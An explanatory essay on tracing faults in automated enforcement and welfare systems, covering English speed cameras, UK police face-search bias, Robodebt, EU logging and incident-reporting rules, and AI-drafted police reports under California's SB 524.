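In *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), National Highways apologised and promised refunds and the removal of wrongly imposed penalty points. Most drivers couldn't have known that anything was wrong, but they didn't have to apply because the police would contact them. The minister also ordered a search of the records back to 2019.

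Some losses are harder to refund. In the House of Lords, Lord Young asked about people who had lost their licences and then their jobs. Lord Hendy replied that drivers could send National Highways evidence of such costs. Lord Burnett pointed out that insurers often don't explain why a premium has risen, so a driver may struggle to prove what the penalty points cost. Lord Hendy thought that comparing one year's premium with the next ought to count as evidence.

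Police chiefs went further and told the forces concerned to cancel other cases in progress from these cameras, whether or not the fault had affected them. The cancelled cases included more than 36,000 speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of accepting a fine and points, according to *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* (Visavadia, 2026). That is about 14 courses for every wrong activation found, and most of those drivers had presumably been speeding. An authority that traces a fault late may therefore have to drop many valid cases as well as compensate people it wrongly penalised.

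The repair also took longer than ministers had suggested. In December 2025 the government said it had agreed a solution approved by the Home Office. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) quotes a minister who told Parliament in October 2026 that the solution was still "undergoing thorough testing". The testing then revealed a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade.

In November the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the official certification that lets police use a model of camera for enforcement. Jervis (2026) reports in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* that this made the cameras effectively unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways said it was ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility. A filter for the known errors can protect drivers from them, but it can't rule out errors with a different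 cause.

### Two cameras in Ireland and a junction in China

Ireland had to invalidate more than 2,700 speeding offences because of faults in two static cameras, according to state auditor findings reported by Cunningham (2026) in *C&AG*. The fines totalled hundreds of thousands of euros, and the drivers' penalty points also had to be removed.

The total is almost the same as in England, but it averages about 1,350 offences per Irish camera and only 17 wrong activations per English one. A fault concentrated in two devices should be easier to find. If one camera records 400 offences a month and others on similar roads record 100, someone can send an engineer to inspect it. That comparison would have been useless in England, where the fault added less than one activation a month to most cameras.

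The errors were even more concentrated in Foshan, in southern China. Chinese media reported in 2021 that about 620,000 drivers had been caught at one motorway junction, where many crossed a solid line while trying to take the correct branch. At the usual 200 yuan each, the fines would have totalled more than 120 million yuan.

The Foshan camera may have worked perfectly. The cars in its pictures really had crossed the line, so checking the pictures against what happened would have found no error. The fault was in the road layout, which ordinary drivers couldn't follow. Only the number of drivers caught points to this fault, because it is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of people chose to break the same rule in the same place. A traffic authority could set a limit on fines per camera, above which an engineer must inspect the road before it issues more, but an authority that depends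 on the income has less reason to do so.

### A bias that police leaders knew about

In the English camera case, National Highways took months to understand what was wrong. British police leaders knew about a bias in the Police National Database's face-search software for more than a year before the public did.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office. It measured, among other things, how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database still returned a candidate. At one of the lower threshold settings, this rate differed enormously between groups.

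| Person searched for | Searches that wrongly returned a candidate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

An operator who checks the candidates can reduce the number of errors without reducing this inequality. Suppose operators reject 90% of false candidates from every group. The software returns a false candidate in about four of every 10,000 searches for white people who aren't in the database, and on average fewer than one gets past the operator. For black women, it returns a false candidate in 990 of every 10,000 such searches, and 99 get past. Even with equally careful checks, black women would face a risk about 250 times as high, and no operator could discover this from a single search.

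The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. According to the council's documents, the change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were losing leads.

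The forces had reason to complain, because a search that returns nothing can leave a rapist or a burglar unidentified. Some of the lost candidates were surely the right people, but the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many. The police hadn't recorded what happened to each candidate, so they couldn't compare the number of culprits they would have missed with the number of innocent people they would have left alone.

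Forces could also have taken the less drastic option of keeping the lower threshold for the most serious crimes and requiring a second examiner and independent evidence before anyone approached a candidate. The software would still have been biased, but fewer people would have been exposed to that bias.

After the laboratory's results became public in December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. British law requires a police force to report many personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, but a breach means a security failure, such as a stolen laptop. The requirement doesn't cover a biased algorithm that works as its supplier built it, even if it wrongly lists many people.

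The test also didn't identify anyone who had been wrongly investigated. To find them, forces would have to review old searches, which they didn't always record.

### Robodebt and the warnings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault that a caseworker could quickly explain. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights, much as Michigan's MiDAS did with three months' earnings, and treated the result as the person's actual income.

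Averaging income over the year would make someone who earned $26,000 in the first half, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half, appear to have hidden $13,000. Averaging gives the right answer only if pay barely changes, and people who need benefits for part of the year have usually had a change in pay.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they had also investigated. An officer who saw a mismatch could ask an employer for payslips before deciding that anyone owed money. These investigations limited the department to about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed most of that work and made recipients prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the documents, the system used the average. At its height it started about 20,000 cases a week.

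In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that the law didn't support using averages in this way. Staff who handled the debts complained that many were wrong. One of them, compliance officer Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain the problems.

Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal to test the point. It accepted the results for the people concerned and kept using averages for everyone else. Decisions at that level of the tribunal weren't normally published, so other recipients couldn't easily use them. An appeal system can thus correct errors reliably and still leave their cause in place, because paying one successful claimant costs an agency much less than admitting that its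 method is unlawful.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The following year it agreed to refund about $720 million.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that the warnings failed because senior officials were determined to deliver the savings ministers wanted, and that some acted dishonestly to hide the scheme's legal weakness. Staff raised concerns through managers who were responsible for delivering the scheme. Better logs would have helped very little, because the department already had complaints, legal advice and tribunal rulings. It needed someone who had the power to stop the scheme and wouldn't have to explain the missing savings.

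The British police and the Australian department had the same difficulty with suspension. Suspending a system causes an immediate and visible loss of leads or revenue, while the people who benefit may not know they are at risk. A regulator or auditor doesn't bear that loss, which is a good reason to send it test results and warnings automatically.

### What the law requires authorities to log

European law requires some of the records needed to trace faults. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive obliges police to log when they collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. The data protection authority can ask to see these logs.

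This logging rule is mainly a safeguard against snooping. It would help catch an officer who looked up a former girlfriend, but it doesn't require a record of whether a reviewer accepted a face match or why. Britain copied the rule, then removed the duty to log the reason in its 2025 data law. The government argued that an officer who misused the system was unlikely to record the real reason. That is a fair point, but the reasons logged by honest officers can still help explain mistakes.

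Article 12 of the AI Act is closer to what tracing requires. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

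Because the log must identify who verified each match, a court can find out who confirmed a match before a wrongful arrest. But Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to show what each person decided, how long they took or why they rejected a match. An authority that recorded only the minimum could know that an officer had checked 500 matches but not how many the officer had rejected.

Under Article 19, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the authority that uses the system. Six months is short for a fault that may go unnoticed for years. If National Highways had kept only six months of records when the police reported the M5 case in January 2025, it could have traced errors back only to about July 2024. But longer storage means keeping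 more information about innocent people. An authority could reduce that intrusion by deleting the pictures and keeping only the time, the device, the result and the reviewer's reason.

These articles won't apply to most police systems until December 2027. They probably wouldn't cover a fault like the English one even if it happened in an EU country, because it isn't obvious that an ordinary speed camera is AI, let alone a high-risk AI system.

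### Which faults the authorities must report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must report once it has established that its system is linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death. A public body that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority.

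A wrongful arrest caused by a false match could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but the police might describe it as the detective's failure, as Detroit's police chief did after Robert Williams's arrest. The supplier usually learns of an arrest only if the police or a journalist mentions it. The Act also exempts sensitive operational data from what police have to pass on, with good reason, since a report about a failed search could reveal whom the police are watching. But the exempt details may be the ones an engineer needs, such as the two images that the software wrongly matched.

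The larger gap concerns errors that reviewers catch. If an officer correctly rejects a false match, no serious incident has occurred, so nobody has to report it. Repeated rejections with the same cause would be a strong warning that a similar false match might get through. In US aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so analysts can look for patterns before there is a crash. Police forces could pool rejected matches in a similar way without including names or details of investigations.

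### When the first draft disappears

Some American police departments use software to draft reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, a large supplier of body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report. The officer fills in gaps, corrects the text and signs it. The report may then help a prosecutor decide on charges, so the officer, like someone who checks camera fines, is reviewing a system's output before enforcement action.

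Some errors are easy to catch. A draft from a test in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog, apparently because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A reviewer is less likely to notice a sentence that attributes one person's words to another, or states that a suspect "refused" to answer a question the suspect hadn't heard.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in July 2025 that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, didn't keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a false sentence later appears in a signed report, nobody can use the draft to check whether it came from the software or the officer, so the officer and Axon can each blame the other.

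The difference between the software's draft and the signed report is a log of the human review. With 1,000 such pairs, a department could see which mistakes the software keeps making and which officers sign drafts without changing a word. Axon's position has some merit, because police don't usually keep every version of a report that an officer types, and a defence lawyer could make a great deal of an error that the officer had properly removed. But an officer who corrects a draft is rejecting a system's output, not changing their own account.

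European rules might not require that evidence to be kept. A log under the Law Enforcement Directive could show who opened the recording and when, but it wouldn't necessarily contain the draft. A tool that only writes up an officer's recording may also fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, in which case Articles 12 and 19 wouldn't apply.

A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 524, requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to include a disclosure. Under the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, the officer must also sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and must record who used the software and which video or audio recordings were used to produce the draft.

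A Californian defence lawyer who obtains these records can compare the recording, the draft and the signed report to see where an error entered. The law also partly addresses Axon's worry by specifying that a draft isn't the officer's own statement, so a lawyer can't simply treat a sentence cut from the AI draft as something the officer claimed.

But the law doesn't require anyone to compare drafts across cases or report recurring errors to the supplier. If the software regularly misheard a particular accent, 50 officers could each correct it once and file an accurate report. The department's archive would then contain evidence of the fault, but the supplier might never hear of it.
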